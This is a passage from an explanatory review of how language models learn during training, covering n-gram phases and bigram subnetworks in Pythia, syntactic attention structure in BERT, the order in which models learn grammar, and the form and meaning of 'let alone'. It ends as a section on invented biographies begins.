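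### What a finished model keeps from the early stage

Word frequency still has a positive coefficient at the end of training, even with 5-gram probability in the regression. If two words are equally probable after the four preceding words, a finished model tends to give the more common one a higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues call this overweighting, and it is the clearest sign in their data that the first phase has a lasting effect. Some of it may not be a mistake. Many five-word sequences never occur in a corpus, so the researchers estimated their probabilities from shorter sequences, and word frequency might correct some of the error in those estimates.

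Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the early bigram stage inside trained models. They froze each model's weights and searched for a small subset that would still predict each token as bigram counts do when almost all the other weights were set to zero. The search left alone the weights that convert tokens into vectors and back. To check the match, they measured the correlation between the subset's loss on each token and the loss from bigram counts, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

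| Pythia model | Correlation with bigram counts, whole model | Correlation with bigram counts, best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| 160 million weights | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| 410 million weights | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| 1 billion weights | 0.632 | 0.987 |

The predictions of larger Pythia models differ more from bigram counts, but every model contains a set of weights that reproduces the counts closely. About 10 million weights are enough in each model, so the set makes up a smaller share of larger models. In the model with 1 billion weights, a set of only 0.17% of the searched weights reached a correlation of 0.959 with the counts.

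Chang and Bergen also traced these subnetworks through training. In the largest Pythia model they studied, the bigram subnetwork was most compact at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had come closest to bigram counts. The model was evidently still getting better at encoding word pairs after its predictions had begun to depend on more than those pairs. The subnetwork then became less compact, and with 500,000 weights its correlation with the counts fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused these weights for subtler predictions.

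Finding a bigram subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, since the search also found one, with a poorer match, in an untrained model. Removing the subnetwork is a stronger test. When Chang and Bergen did this, the loss rose about as much as when they removed a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the model's behaviour as well as possible. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Without the bigram subnetwork, the models wrote text that repeated a single common token.

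The finished model therefore depends on these weights, but its answers are not necessarily bigram predictions. Most of the weights are in the early layers, especially the first layer's feed-forward block, which turns information about the current token into a first guess at the next one. Later layers build on that guess, so removing it would damage correct predictions as well as superficial ones.

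Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found one way a model can build on an early statistic. In the Pythia model with 70 million weights, they studied a set of German trigrams and a single neuron that is active on German text. The model learned to predict the trigrams around checkpoint 10, and by checkpoint 13 the neuron's activity already distinguished German from English well. At first the trigram predictions did not depend on the neuron. Before checkpoint 30, replacing its activity with its average on English text hardly affected them, but by the end of training the same replacement more than doubled the loss on the trigrams.

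The connection formed gradually, and the model did not get better at the trigrams when it formed. The early German trigrams survived, but the model came to use them only in German text. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection keeps the trigrams from interfering with other languages in this way. They examined a single circuit in a very small model in detail and selected trigrams for which the neuron mattered, so their study cannot show how common such connections are. Most of the other 228 neurons that at some point distinguished German from English lost that ability soon after the early jump in performance, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

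Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs of the same model. The models' predictions came closest to unigram probabilities around step 1,000, then to bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram probabilities in turn. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on many individual tokens jumped up or down. These jumps were similar in all five runs, although each run had different starting weights and a different order of examples. Chang and colleagues infer that the models could learn some things only after learning others.

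The models' predictions were least stable for improbable continuations. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by adding up every rise in the loss on a token. A token's frequency explained 8% of the differences in forgetting, and its 5-gram probability explained another 15%. Of 269 tokens that the models forgot strongly but ended up predicting very well, 92% had at least one rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits that was later reversed.

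Other tokens had misleading acquisition dates. Among the tokens with the earliest dates, 122 were also among the least probable continuations. For 89% of these, the loss was lowest within the first 1,000 steps and then rose by more than 2.5 bits, and for 96%, it never improved on chance by more than 5%. The models had probably not learned these tokens at all. Early predictions, which depended mostly on word frequency, were slightly better for these tokens than later ones.

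Chang and colleagues describe training as early n-gram learning followed by a slow refinement of the improbable sequences. On this account, later training corrects the early predictions where they are wrong and leaves most of them in place. The finished models still showed traces of the early stage in their writing. The models repeated some three-word phrase at least three times in 10.8% of their completions at 10,000 steps and in 4.7% at a million steps.

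### When the counts are wrong

Even a perfect predictor of English would correlate strongly with n-grams, because real text follows them too. Most words in a coherent text are also related to the words around them. For both reasons, the regression of Michaelov and colleagues would explain much of such a predictor's output. After "the United", for example, the predictor would give "States" a high probability, and so would a table of word pairs. The 50% of variance that the regression still explains in large models is equally consistent with a model that counts word sequences and one that understands the sentence.

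Only cases where the counts and the content disagree, as with Australia's capital, can show which one a model follows, and there is little direct evidence on such cases. With the altered photographs, one such case, the early reliance on simple statistics faded. The random text is weaker evidence because pair frequencies were the right guide to it, but the rise in loss after step 256 shows that the Pythia models had stopped following them closely. Neither experiment shows what a finished language model does when a common phrase leads to a wrong answer.

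Michaelov and colleagues cite several studies of fully trained models in which relying on the counts led to errors. As models grow and train on more text, they continue to wrongly predict highly probable n-grams and words that are merely related to the context, and some may do so more often. For instance, a model with this weakness would give a proverb's usual ending even when the prompt asks for a different last word. These findings suggest that models can keep relying on surface statistics after they have learned meaning and facts, at least for very familiar phrases. Michaelov and colleagues propose testing whether regressions like theirs can predict which models are most prone to such errors.

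## Grammar in BERT, and what happened when it was held back

The Pythia checkpoints show that models match word-sequence statistics early in training. They cannot show whether what a model learns early helps or hinders what it learns later, because every Pythia model went through much the same stages. To find out, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, identified a simple structure that BERT develops shortly before it gets good at grammar. They held that structure back in some training runs, strengthened it in others and compared the resulting models.

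### Masked words and their grammatical neighbours

BERT is a masked language model. In each text, 15% of the tokens are hidden, and BERT predicts them from the words on both sides. If "nests" is the hidden word in "The bird builds ugly nests", the best clues are "builds", which needs an object that a bird can build, and "ugly", which usually comes before a noun.

Dependency grammar describes such links. It connects each word to the one word it depends on, called its parent, except for the main verb, which has none:

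| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | bird | article of a noun |
| bird | builds | subject of a verb |
| builds | none | main verb |
| ugly | nests | adjective modifying a noun |
| nests | builds | object of a verb |

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the tokens. Earlier research had found that some heads in trained BERT models specialise. For example, one head might give the most weight to links between adjectives and nouns, and another to links between verbs and objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. Ordinary training doesn't tell the model which words are grammatically linked or how, so the structure develops purely from predicting hidden words.

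To measure it, they treat each head as a crude parser. The head's predicted parent for a word is the other word that shares the largest attention weight with it, in either direction. They use the most accurate head for each relation, and the score is the percentage of words whose parents these heads find. If the heads find the right parents for "The", "bird" and "ugly" but link "nests" to "ugly", the score is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

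To test grammar itself, Chen and colleagues used BLiMP, the most widely used collection of English minimal pairs, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each covering one grammatical contrast. They hid each token of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the correct tokens. In their example, "These patients do respect themselves" averages −0.8 per token and the same sentence with "himself" averages −6.0, so the model passes because it scores the grammatical sentence higher.

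BLiMP mostly tests form, but some sets also depend on meaning. One contrasts "Galileo had talked to Bell" with "This car had talked to Bell", which is odd only because cars do not talk.

### The order of events in ordinary training

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia and books, three times with different random seeds. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. The loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, which is 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but its batch size and sequence length work out to 13 billion.)

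They dated each event by the point at which a curve bends upwards most sharply. For a measure f and an interval Δ, this is the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

If a score is 20, 22 and 40 at three consecutive checkpoints, the middle checkpoint's value is the second increase minus the first, 18 − 2 = 16. This rule finds the start of a rise, while the 90% point falls near its end.

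The attention score rose first, sharply and within a brief window at a consistent point in each run, just as the loss began its steep fall. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply during this second part of the fall. The structure inside the network therefore appeared before the grammatical ability that a test can detect.

The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of training steps. Five BERT runs published by other researchers fit the same account, although their checkpoints were too far apart to separate the events.

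Across 25 published, fully trained BERT models that differ in their random seeds, however, the attention score did not correlate with either BLiMP or the loss. This may be because the structure only needs to reach a threshold. In runs where Chen and colleagues strengthened it, the BLiMP score began to rise before the attention score had levelled off.

### A penalty on attention between related words

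To change the structure during training, Chen and colleagues added a term, called a regulariser, to the loss:

total loss = loss on hidden words + λ × sum of γ over all pairs of parent and dependent.

An automatic parser supplied the pairs of related words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ penalises attention between related words, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards that attention and promotes the structure.

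If the largest weights between "builds" and "nests" are 0.6 and 0.3, γ is their sum, 0.9. At the λ used for suppression, 0.001, this pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. A text of 400 words has nearly 400 such pairs, which together could add about 0.36, compared with a loss of 1.77 for ordinary BERT after 100,000 steps. Since γ takes the largest weight in any head, the penalty applies whichever head the structure is in.

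The table gives averages over three runs, with scores out of 100. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. The researchers trained each model briefly on each task before testing it.

| Structure during training | Loss at 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss at 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 74 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 |
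| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 | 1.76 | 73 | 62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 | 1.55 | 75 | 76 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 | 2.17 | 63 | 77 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered BLiMP scores by 7 points at 100,000 steps and by 13 points at 300,000. The standard errors are as high as 5 points, so it is unclear whether the gap widened, but it did not close. On GLUE, the suppressed models had almost caught up by 300,000 steps. They seem to have reached a similar level of understanding with much weaker grammar, although the extra training on each task may hide differences.

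Promoting the structure lowered the loss early on, but at 100,000 steps the models trained this way were no better than ordinary ones on BLiMP and 15 points worse on GLUE. Some of this harm may come from the regulariser, which kept rewarding attention to grammatical neighbours even where attention to other words would have been more useful.

Brief suppression worked best at first. Models in which suppression ended after 3,000 steps developed the structure sooner and more strongly than ordinary BERT, and their loss at 100,000 steps was slightly but significantly lower. The differences on GLUE and BLiMP were too small to distinguish from noise. By 300,000 steps the loss was the same, so brief suppression sped up learning without improving the model in the long run.

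### The rival strategy

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical structure, the loss had a different sharp drop at around 6,000 steps, well before the drop in ordinary training. For a time, the suppressed models had the lowest loss. The researchers infer that these models were learning some other useful strategy, which the grammatical structure normally crowds out.

To find out how the suppressed models predict words, Chen and colleagues cut segments of different lengths from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each and recorded the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppressed models improved on the longest segments first and on shorter ones later. They also put less of their attention on nearby tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models predict a word from the general content of a wide context, much like a bag-of-words model, which uses the words around a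 gap but ignores their order. For example, "eggs", "feathers" and "branch" anywhere in a passage would make "nests" more likely. They consider the attention evidence weak, because a large attention weight does not prove that the model uses the token.

When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty well before the rival strategy appeared, the grammatical structure developed normally. When they removed it afterwards, the sudden rise in the attention score never happened. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended while the rival strategy was emerging. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot go through the rival transition and then the grammatical one.

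They argue that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar but competes with other useful traits. If so, an early, simple solution can both help and hinder the learning of later abilities. Neither can happen in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, because the patterns it learns don't affect one another.

There is fairly good evidence that the attention structure is a step towards learning grammar. BLiMP scores always rose after the attention score did, even when the researchers changed when the attention score rose. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty may also have suppressed something closely related to the structure, and grammar might depend on that instead. Grammar also doesn't depend entirely on the structure, since models with the structure suppressed still scored above chance.

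The evidence that it is an obstacle is weaker. The gain from 3,000 steps of suppression was small and had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The remaining evidence is that no run developed both the rival strategy and the full grammatical structure, and this comes from only one kind of model. The runs stopped at 300,000 steps because longer ones often became numerically unstable.

### Similar order, different models

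Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) looked beyond BERT in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, asking whether different models learn grammar in the same order. They trained small GPT-2 and Transformer-XL models on next-word prediction and tested them on BLiMP throughout training. This gave each checkpoint 67 scores, and they measured how strongly the scores of two checkpoints correlated.

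Four models that differed only in their random seeds had almost identical profiles after 10,000 steps. Two GPT-2 models of different sizes learned at different speeds, but their profiles correlated above 0.9 when the researchers compared checkpoints with the same loss. Changing the training data had more effect than changing the seed, though the effect shrank as training went on. A model's average score approximately predicts which phenomena it has mastered. This does not hold for 5-gram models, so the order in which neural models learn the phenomena doesn't simply reflect the difficulty of the tests.

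To see what the models relied on early in training, Choshen and colleagues compared them with simpler ones. A unigram model, which uses only word frequency, gets 7 of the 67 sets entirely right and 8 entirely wrong. In those 8, the wrong sentence always has the more common word. The small GPT-2 model also started at 0% on three of those 8 sets but improved later, so its early reliance on word frequency faded with training.

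They also built a version of GPT-2 that averages the preceding words, ignoring their order. At first the ordinary GPT-2's profile was more similar to this bag-of-words model than to any n-gram model. Later it became more similar to the n-gram models, which do use word order, and then those similarities declined too. This roughly matches the n-gram phases in Pythia, but with an earlier stage in which the identity of nearby words matters more than their order.

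The same reliance can make a model look better than it is. On some test sets, scores started high and then fell. A model can get everything right on one of these sets by always choosing "she" or "he" over "herself" or "himself", and on another just by assigning a higher probability to "not ever" than to "probably ever". Choshen and colleagues suggest that the models followed such word statistics early in training, and that their scores fell when they began to use other information.

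### What later checkpoint studies confirm and correct

Both studies used models that are small by present standards, and BERT does not predict the next word as chatbots do. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found the same sequence in GPT-2 and Pythia, which do predict the next word. Syntactic attention structure rose suddenly before BLiMP scores improved. They also found that suppressing this structure in two-layer GPT-2 models, using the regulariser of Chen and colleagues, again lowered BLiMP scores.

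Models with the structure suppressed also tended to predict human reading times better at the end of training. People read improbable words more slowly, so researchers can test how well a model's word probabilities predict reading times. The fit usually peaked at about the time the structure appeared and declined afterwards.

The transition happens at different points in training for different models. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), the 1-billion-weight Pythia model went from about 50% to above 90% on subject–verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. OLMo, a comparable open model, improved in stages, at 2 billion, 4 billion and about 33 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the timing in a GPT-2 model also depends on the batch size, so the number of tokens alone does not determine it.

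More recent work also supports the view that models learn form before meaning. *CxMP* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 models solved roughly 80% of the grammar benchmark BLiMP by 50 billion tokens and gained only one or two points afterwards. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) finds that Pythia models started to learn word endings by about 100 million tokens, before their semantic learning took off, but did not master them until somewhere between 1 and 100 billion tokens.

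The idea that a single structure handles all grammar has less support. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), a few heads attended more to the relevant earlier word around the time a model learned each phenomenon, but the heads differed between phenomena. However, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that some heads have several uses. Amplifying three heads in a finished Pythia model improved or maintained its scores across BLiMP. For subject–verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, where word-pair counts help least. This shows that the finished model uses these heads, but not that it needed them to learn.

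*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) agrees with Choshen and colleagues that models learn grammar in a consistent order between runs. Within 100 steps, models learned which verbs take an object. They learned finer verb classes after that, and relative clauses only after 1,000 steps. But the order might reflect how often each construction occurs instead of how abstract it is. That would fit the linear theory, in which models learn stronger patterns first.

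The broad ranking of phenomena has also held up in later work. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers. Median accuracy on BLiMP was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for phenomena that combine syntax with meaning, such as what a pronoun can refer to. Models that did well on one phenomenon tended to do well on others. Of the methods in the review, 81% were purely observational, so experiments like that of Chen and colleagues remain uncommon.

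An average score can hide phenomena that a model never learns. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) followed a GPT-2 model through 10 billion tokens. The model ended well below chance on some BLiMP sets, and on one its score rose early and then gradually fell.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, link such failures to the early bigram stage. They trained OPT, a next-token model, on 100 million words and tracked which sentence of each BLiMP pair had the lower perplexity. On average, the model favoured the grammatical sentences from early on in 34 sets. In 9 it favoured the ungrammatical ones at first and the grammatical ones later, and in 24 it favoured the ungrammatical ones throughout. No set changed in the other direction. The pattern had largely settled after 5,000 to 7,000 of the 30,800 training steps.

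One of the 24 contrasts pairs "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". After "is", the word "about" is 649 times as common as "irritating", so word-pair frequencies strongly favour the ungrammatical sentence. Only the missing object at the end shows the error. Manna and colleagues propose that the model learns the misleading preference early and that later training is too weak to reverse it. If so, the model would continue to rely on word-pair statistics over grammar in such cases.

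They judged that word pairs explain 12 of the 14 persistent failures that allow a fair test, but they did so by inspecting examples and had not yet trained a bigram model for comparison. Their OPT model also did worse on BLiMP than a simple 5-gram model, so with more training it might have learned some of the sets on which it seems stuck.

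## The form and the meaning of "let alone"

The BERT experiments measured grammar with BLiMP and understanding with GLUE. These benchmarks share no sentences, so a gap between the scores may only mean that one has easier items. Testing the form and the meaning of the same few words avoids part of this problem. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) does this for the English phrases "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind".

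In "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid", "let alone" joins two foods and places them on a scale, with squid as the food he is even less likely to enjoy. Charles Fillmore and two other linguists described these properties in 1988. Construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, treats such phrases as constructions, which are pairings of a form with a meaning, and holds that people learn the form and the meaning together. A model that learns the form long before the meaning does not learn constructions the way these theories describe.

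The four phrases are rare. In the Pile, the training text for the Pythia models, "let alone" occurs about 2.9 times per million tokens. "Much less" occurs 5.5 times, but often in an ordinary comparison such as "much less money". Scivetti and colleagues checked 100 examples of each phrase in a corpus of American English. All 100 examples of "let alone" used the construction, compared with 44 for "much less", 38 for "not to mention" and 31 for "never mind".

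### Tiny rocks and huge ones

To test form, the researchers changed a sentence in a way that grammar allows with "and" but not with "let alone". One of their starting sentences is "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one."

| Change | Result with "let alone" |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole clause | I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone I couldn't lift a huge one. |
| Remove the negation | I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one. |
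| Move the rocks to the front | A tiny rock, let alone a huge one, I couldn't lift. |

All three results are ungrammatical, but each becomes grammatical if "and" replaces "let alone". A model passes an item if the change raises its loss more with "let alone" than with "and". The comparison is necessary because some changes, such as moving the rocks to the front, make a sentence less probable with either one.

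To test meaning, the researchers added a second sentence that either follows from the first or contradicts it. After the original sentence about the rocks, "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" follows, and the same sentence with "harder" is a contradiction. However, a model might favour "easier" just because it has learned that small rocks are light. Scivetti and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which implies nothing about which rock is harder to lift. For each opening sentence they computed

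gap = loss on the "harder" sentence − loss on the "easier" sentence.

A model passes if the gap is larger after "let alone" than after "or". With invented numbers:

| Opening sentence | Loss on "easier" | Loss on "harder" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| with "let alone" | 20 bits | 24 bits | 4 bits |
| with "or" | 20.5 bits | 23 bits | 2.5 bits |

This model favours "easier" by 2.5 bits even without "let alone", and the phrase adds another 1.5, so the model passes. A model that has learned about rocks but not about the phrase has the same gap in both rows, apart from small random differences, so it passes about half of the items, which is the chance level. The size of the difference does not affect the score, so a high score means that the phrase reliably moves a model's predictions in the right direction, though perhaps only slightly.

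The researchers also swapped the two rocks. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift, which contradicts world knowledge. A model passes these items if "let alone" shifts its predictions towards the false conclusion, compared with "or".

Scivetti and colleagues built about 3,500 pairs of sentences for each phrase from 198 templates. They balanced the items so that a model could not score well by preferring the more common of the two words or a particular order of the objects. The templates cover only four scales, and 112 templates use the scale from good to bad, while 2 use the scale from bright to dim. They acknowledge that more scales, or less common ones, might change the results, especially for small models.

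### Form at every size, meaning mostly in larger models

Scivetti and colleagues tested 36 models with between 68 million and 13 billion weights. The eight Pythia models in the comparison trained on the same text, about 260 billion tokens, and differ mainly in size:

| Pythia model | Form, % correct | Meaning, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 95.7 | 51.1 |
| 160 million weights | 98.0 | 36.2 |
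| 410 million weights | 99.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 billion weights | 97.5 | 71.3 |
| 1.4 billion weights | 96.7 | 56.9 |
| 2.8 billion weights | 96.4 | 86.7 |
| 6.9 billion weights | 98.6 | 82.3 |
| 12 billion weights | 96.3 | 96.5 |

The smallest Pythia model scores about as well as the largest on form but no better than chance on meaning, although "let alone" must have appeared more than 700,000 times during its training. Every next-token model tested on form, within the Pythia family or outside it, scored at least 91%.

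They put the threshold for meaning at roughly 400 million weights, but it is loose. Of the 18 models below it, 14 scored under 56%, but one with 150 million weights reached 78% and one with 375 million reached 84.8%. Above the threshold, scores range from 52% to 96.5%, and only three models passed 90%. The largest model, OLMo2 with 13 billion weights, scored 63.9%. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the number of weights and the score, but many large models still had a poor grasp of the phrases.

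The amount of training text mattered less than model size. When Scivetti and colleagues fitted the effects of model size, amount of text and model type together, only size had a significant effect. The Ettin models all trained on about 2 trillion tokens, but the next-token model with 150 million weights scored 49.7% on meaning, and the one with 400 million scored 84.4%.

The form and meaning tests use the same phrases, but the researchers point out that they require different kinds of knowledge. The form tests also depend on how English joins and moves phrases, and the meaning tests on how it expresses scales. A model that cannot handle a sentence like "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" would fail the meaning test even if it understood "let alone". Part of the gap between the form and meaning results may therefore come from the comparison in the meaning test's second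 sentence.

### Training on as much text as a person hears

In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 97 million weights on about 100 million words, at the upper end of estimates of what a human learner hears. The phrase "let alone" appears in that text fewer than 300 times. An item counted as correct only if the model also passed it with the two objects swapped, so chance was 25%. The models scored 88%, 97% and 99% on the three kinds of ungrammatical change, and 4.9% on meaning.

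A score so far below chance suggests a consistent bias rather than guessing, although the differences in probability behind it were close to zero. The test is also weak because its items contrast objects that differ only in colour, as in "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate". Nothing suggests that green crates are heavier, so a model may fail because the sentence gives no scale for comparing them. The rock sentences of 2026 were meant to avoid this problem. Using them, Scivetti and colleagues found sensitivity to meaning in much smaller models than earlier work had, and they expect that better tests may find it in even smaller ones. GPT-4.1 had scored 94% on the crate sentences, but it answered multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from comparing probabilities.

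Scivetti and colleagues also state that models trained on human-scale text fail all their meaning tests. None of the 36 models they list fits that description, since each was trained on at least 3 billion tokens. The published evidence for the claim is the result with the crates.

The 2025 experiments help explain why models might learn the form so easily. When Scivetti and colleagues deleted every sentence containing one of the four phrases and retrained the models, the form scores were still between 92% and 98%. The scores stayed between 85% and 92% when the researchers also removed simple comparisons with "more than" and "less than". But when they deleted every sentence with the word "let", or every sentence with "alone", the scores for repeated clauses and moved objects fell to between 0% and 6%. The models evidently inferred how the phrase behaves from other uses of its two words. A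 model can therefore score high on form without ever having seen the construction. On the negation test, models that had never seen either word still scored 63%. The researchers suspect the comparison is biased, because "and" may be slightly unusual after a negation.

### When Pythia-12B learned each side

Tests of finished models cannot show whether the successful ones learned form first. Scivetti and colleagues therefore tested 19 logarithmically spaced training checkpoints of the Pythia model with 12 billion weights, and compared its results on the four phrases with its results on other benchmarks.

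The model's score on the form of "let alone" peaked much earlier than its score on the meaning. Its scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and COMPS, a test of the properties that kinds of things have, also levelled off early, before the meaning score had risen above chance. The model therefore gained some knowledge of concepts about as early as grammar, but took much longer to learn to draw the right conclusion from a rare phrase.

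The meaning score climbed gradually, as did the score on EWoK, a benchmark of basic world knowledge from *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). Each EWoK item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and he turns left in one context and right in the other. The targets place the piano to his right, which fits the left turn, or to his left, which fits the right turn. A model passes if it gives each target a higher probability after the context that fits it than after the other context. Neither target is more plausible by itself, so knowing which sentences are common does not help.

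The benchmark covers 11 domains, from social relations to the movement of objects. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models on it in 2024. The best model scored 80%, and people scored 95%. Ivanova and colleagues gave half a point for getting one of the two matches right, so chance was 50%. Scivetti and colleagues put chance at 25%, the rate for getting both matches right by guessing.

Scivetti and colleagues calculated how much each score rose from one checkpoint to the next and correlated these gains. Gains in the meaning of the four phrases had a correlation of 0.48 with gains in EWoK's physical-relations domain, which includes questions about which object is bigger, but almost no correlation with gains in form or on BLiMP. This fits the idea that a model must know which rocks are heavier before it can work out what "let alone" implies about them.

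The evidence is thin, though. Nineteen checkpoints give only 18 gains, and two unrelated series of that length would show a correlation this large, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. EWoK's 11 domains also give more chances for such a correlation to appear. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational and note that removing the relevant world knowledge from training would be a more direct test.

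Pythia-12B learned the sensible and the absurd rock sentences along similar paths, though its final score on the sensible ones was higher. Scivetti and colleagues saw a different pattern in two Ettin models, which they followed through roughly the first 400 billion tokens of training. The models' scores on the sensible sentences jumped early, but their scores on the absurd ones stayed near chance and rose consistently above it only much later. Early on, these models seem to have responded to the phrase only where it agreed with world knowledge they had already learned. A researcher who tested only sensible sentences would have concluded that the models understood the phrase much earlier than they did.

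### A delay in one model, a gap in another

Form led meaning in both the smallest and the largest Pythia model, but the lead lasted only in the smallest. The largest, with 12 billion weights, learned the form early and the meaning late, and finished with a score of about 96% on both. The smallest, with 70 million weights, learned the form but finished no better than chance on meaning. Because it made no gain on meaning, there is no 90% point to compare with the one for form.

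More training of the same kind would probably not have closed the smaller model's gap. The next-token Ettin models with 68 million and 150 million weights saw nearly eight times as much text as any Pythia model, but they too scored no better than chance. This resembles the linear network with too few hidden units, which learned only the strongest patterns however long it trained. If the comparison holds, small models use their limited capacity for patterns that lower the loss more often than the implications of "let alone" do. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMo2 with 13 billion weights also did poorly.

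The scores of a small model at the end of training and a large model early in training can look identical, with both models good at the form of "let alone" but not at its meaning. Someone who tested only one checkpoint of each could not tell whether a model would learn the meaning with more training or would not learn it at all.

### Earlier studies of text and size

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, had found a similar order when they varied the amount of text. They compared RoBERTa-style models, which predict hidden words as BERT does, trained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. They froze each model and trained small classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic labels, such as a word's part of speech, from its internal representations. About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement on syntactic labels,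 and semantic labels needed slightly more. The one commonsense task improved significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. On most tasks in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, scores rose fastest beyond 1 billion words and were still rising at 30 billion.

One explanation Zhang and colleagues consider is that models need far more text to acquire commonsense knowledge. Another is that a model can represent a grammatical feature long before it uses that feature to solve a task. They cite earlier experiments in which RoBERTa learned to recognise linguistic features from little text but needed orders of magnitude more before it preferred them to surface cues. If the second explanation is right, surface cues would have a lead in what the model relies on.

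This comparison uses fully trained models, so the results concern how much text a model needs and not the order of learning within a single run, which can differ. Zhang and colleagues mention other researchers' experiments on T5, another language model, in which about 500 million different words gave similar results to 34 billion. Those models all trained for the same number of steps, so the ones with less text saw it many times.

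Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, varied model size instead. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories using only words a three- or four-year-old would understand, then trained models of about 1 million to 80 million weights on them. GPT-4 marked the models' stories out of 10. Grammar marks levelled off earlier in training than marks for creativity and for consistency with the story's opening. Small models could also write grammatical English without keeping to the plot. One of the smallest scored 6.2 for grammar and 4.8 for consistency, whereas one of the best scored 8.6 and 9.3.

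Consistency overtook grammar only in the raw marks, which are not on a common scale. GPT-4 gave its own stories 8.8 for grammar and 9.9 for consistency. When Eldan and Li rescaled the marks so that GPT-4's own counted as 1, the better model scored 0.97 for grammar and 0.92 for consistency. Staying consistent with a story's opening also requires only a modest grasp of meaning. Still, models with fewer than 10 million weights could write coherent stories about such a simple world, so the size a model needs to learn meaning depends on how much it has to learn. The threshold of 400 million weights applies to rare phrases in models trained on broad collections of text.

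*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* tracks when in training models learn word forms and meaning, but its measure of meaning is weak. To test word forms, it checks at successive checkpoints whether models prefer sentences like "I love books." to ones like "I love book." In the Pythia models, the preference for the correct form levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. To test semantics, it measures how similar the list of numbers representing a word is to the list at the end of training. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion.

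A word's representation can settle without the model understanding the word. The similarity also compares each checkpoint with the last one, so it must peak there, and the date may largely reflect the length of the run. In OLMo3, which trained on far more text, the similarity levelled off at about 2 trillion tokens. The lag behind word forms does describe how the representations change, but the rock sentences are much better evidence about meaning.

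The word-form test is small, with 32 handmade pairs, but it shows that errors learned early can persist. On one pair, every Pythia model preferred "This book is my." to "This book is mine." The researchers attribute this to how often "is my" occurs in the training text. The models kept relying on a common word sequence over the grammar, as the OPT model did with "is about to".

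## Invented biographies, and when a model learns facts

To understand "let alone", a model needed to know both what the phrase means and something about rocks. It should be easier to tell when a model learns a single fact, such as where a person studied, but only if the researcher knows what the training text contains. Ordinary text repeats a fact an unknown number of times in many wordings, and a model can sometimes guess the fact from other clues. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by training models only on biographies they had generated for people who do not exist.

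### Strangers with six attributes

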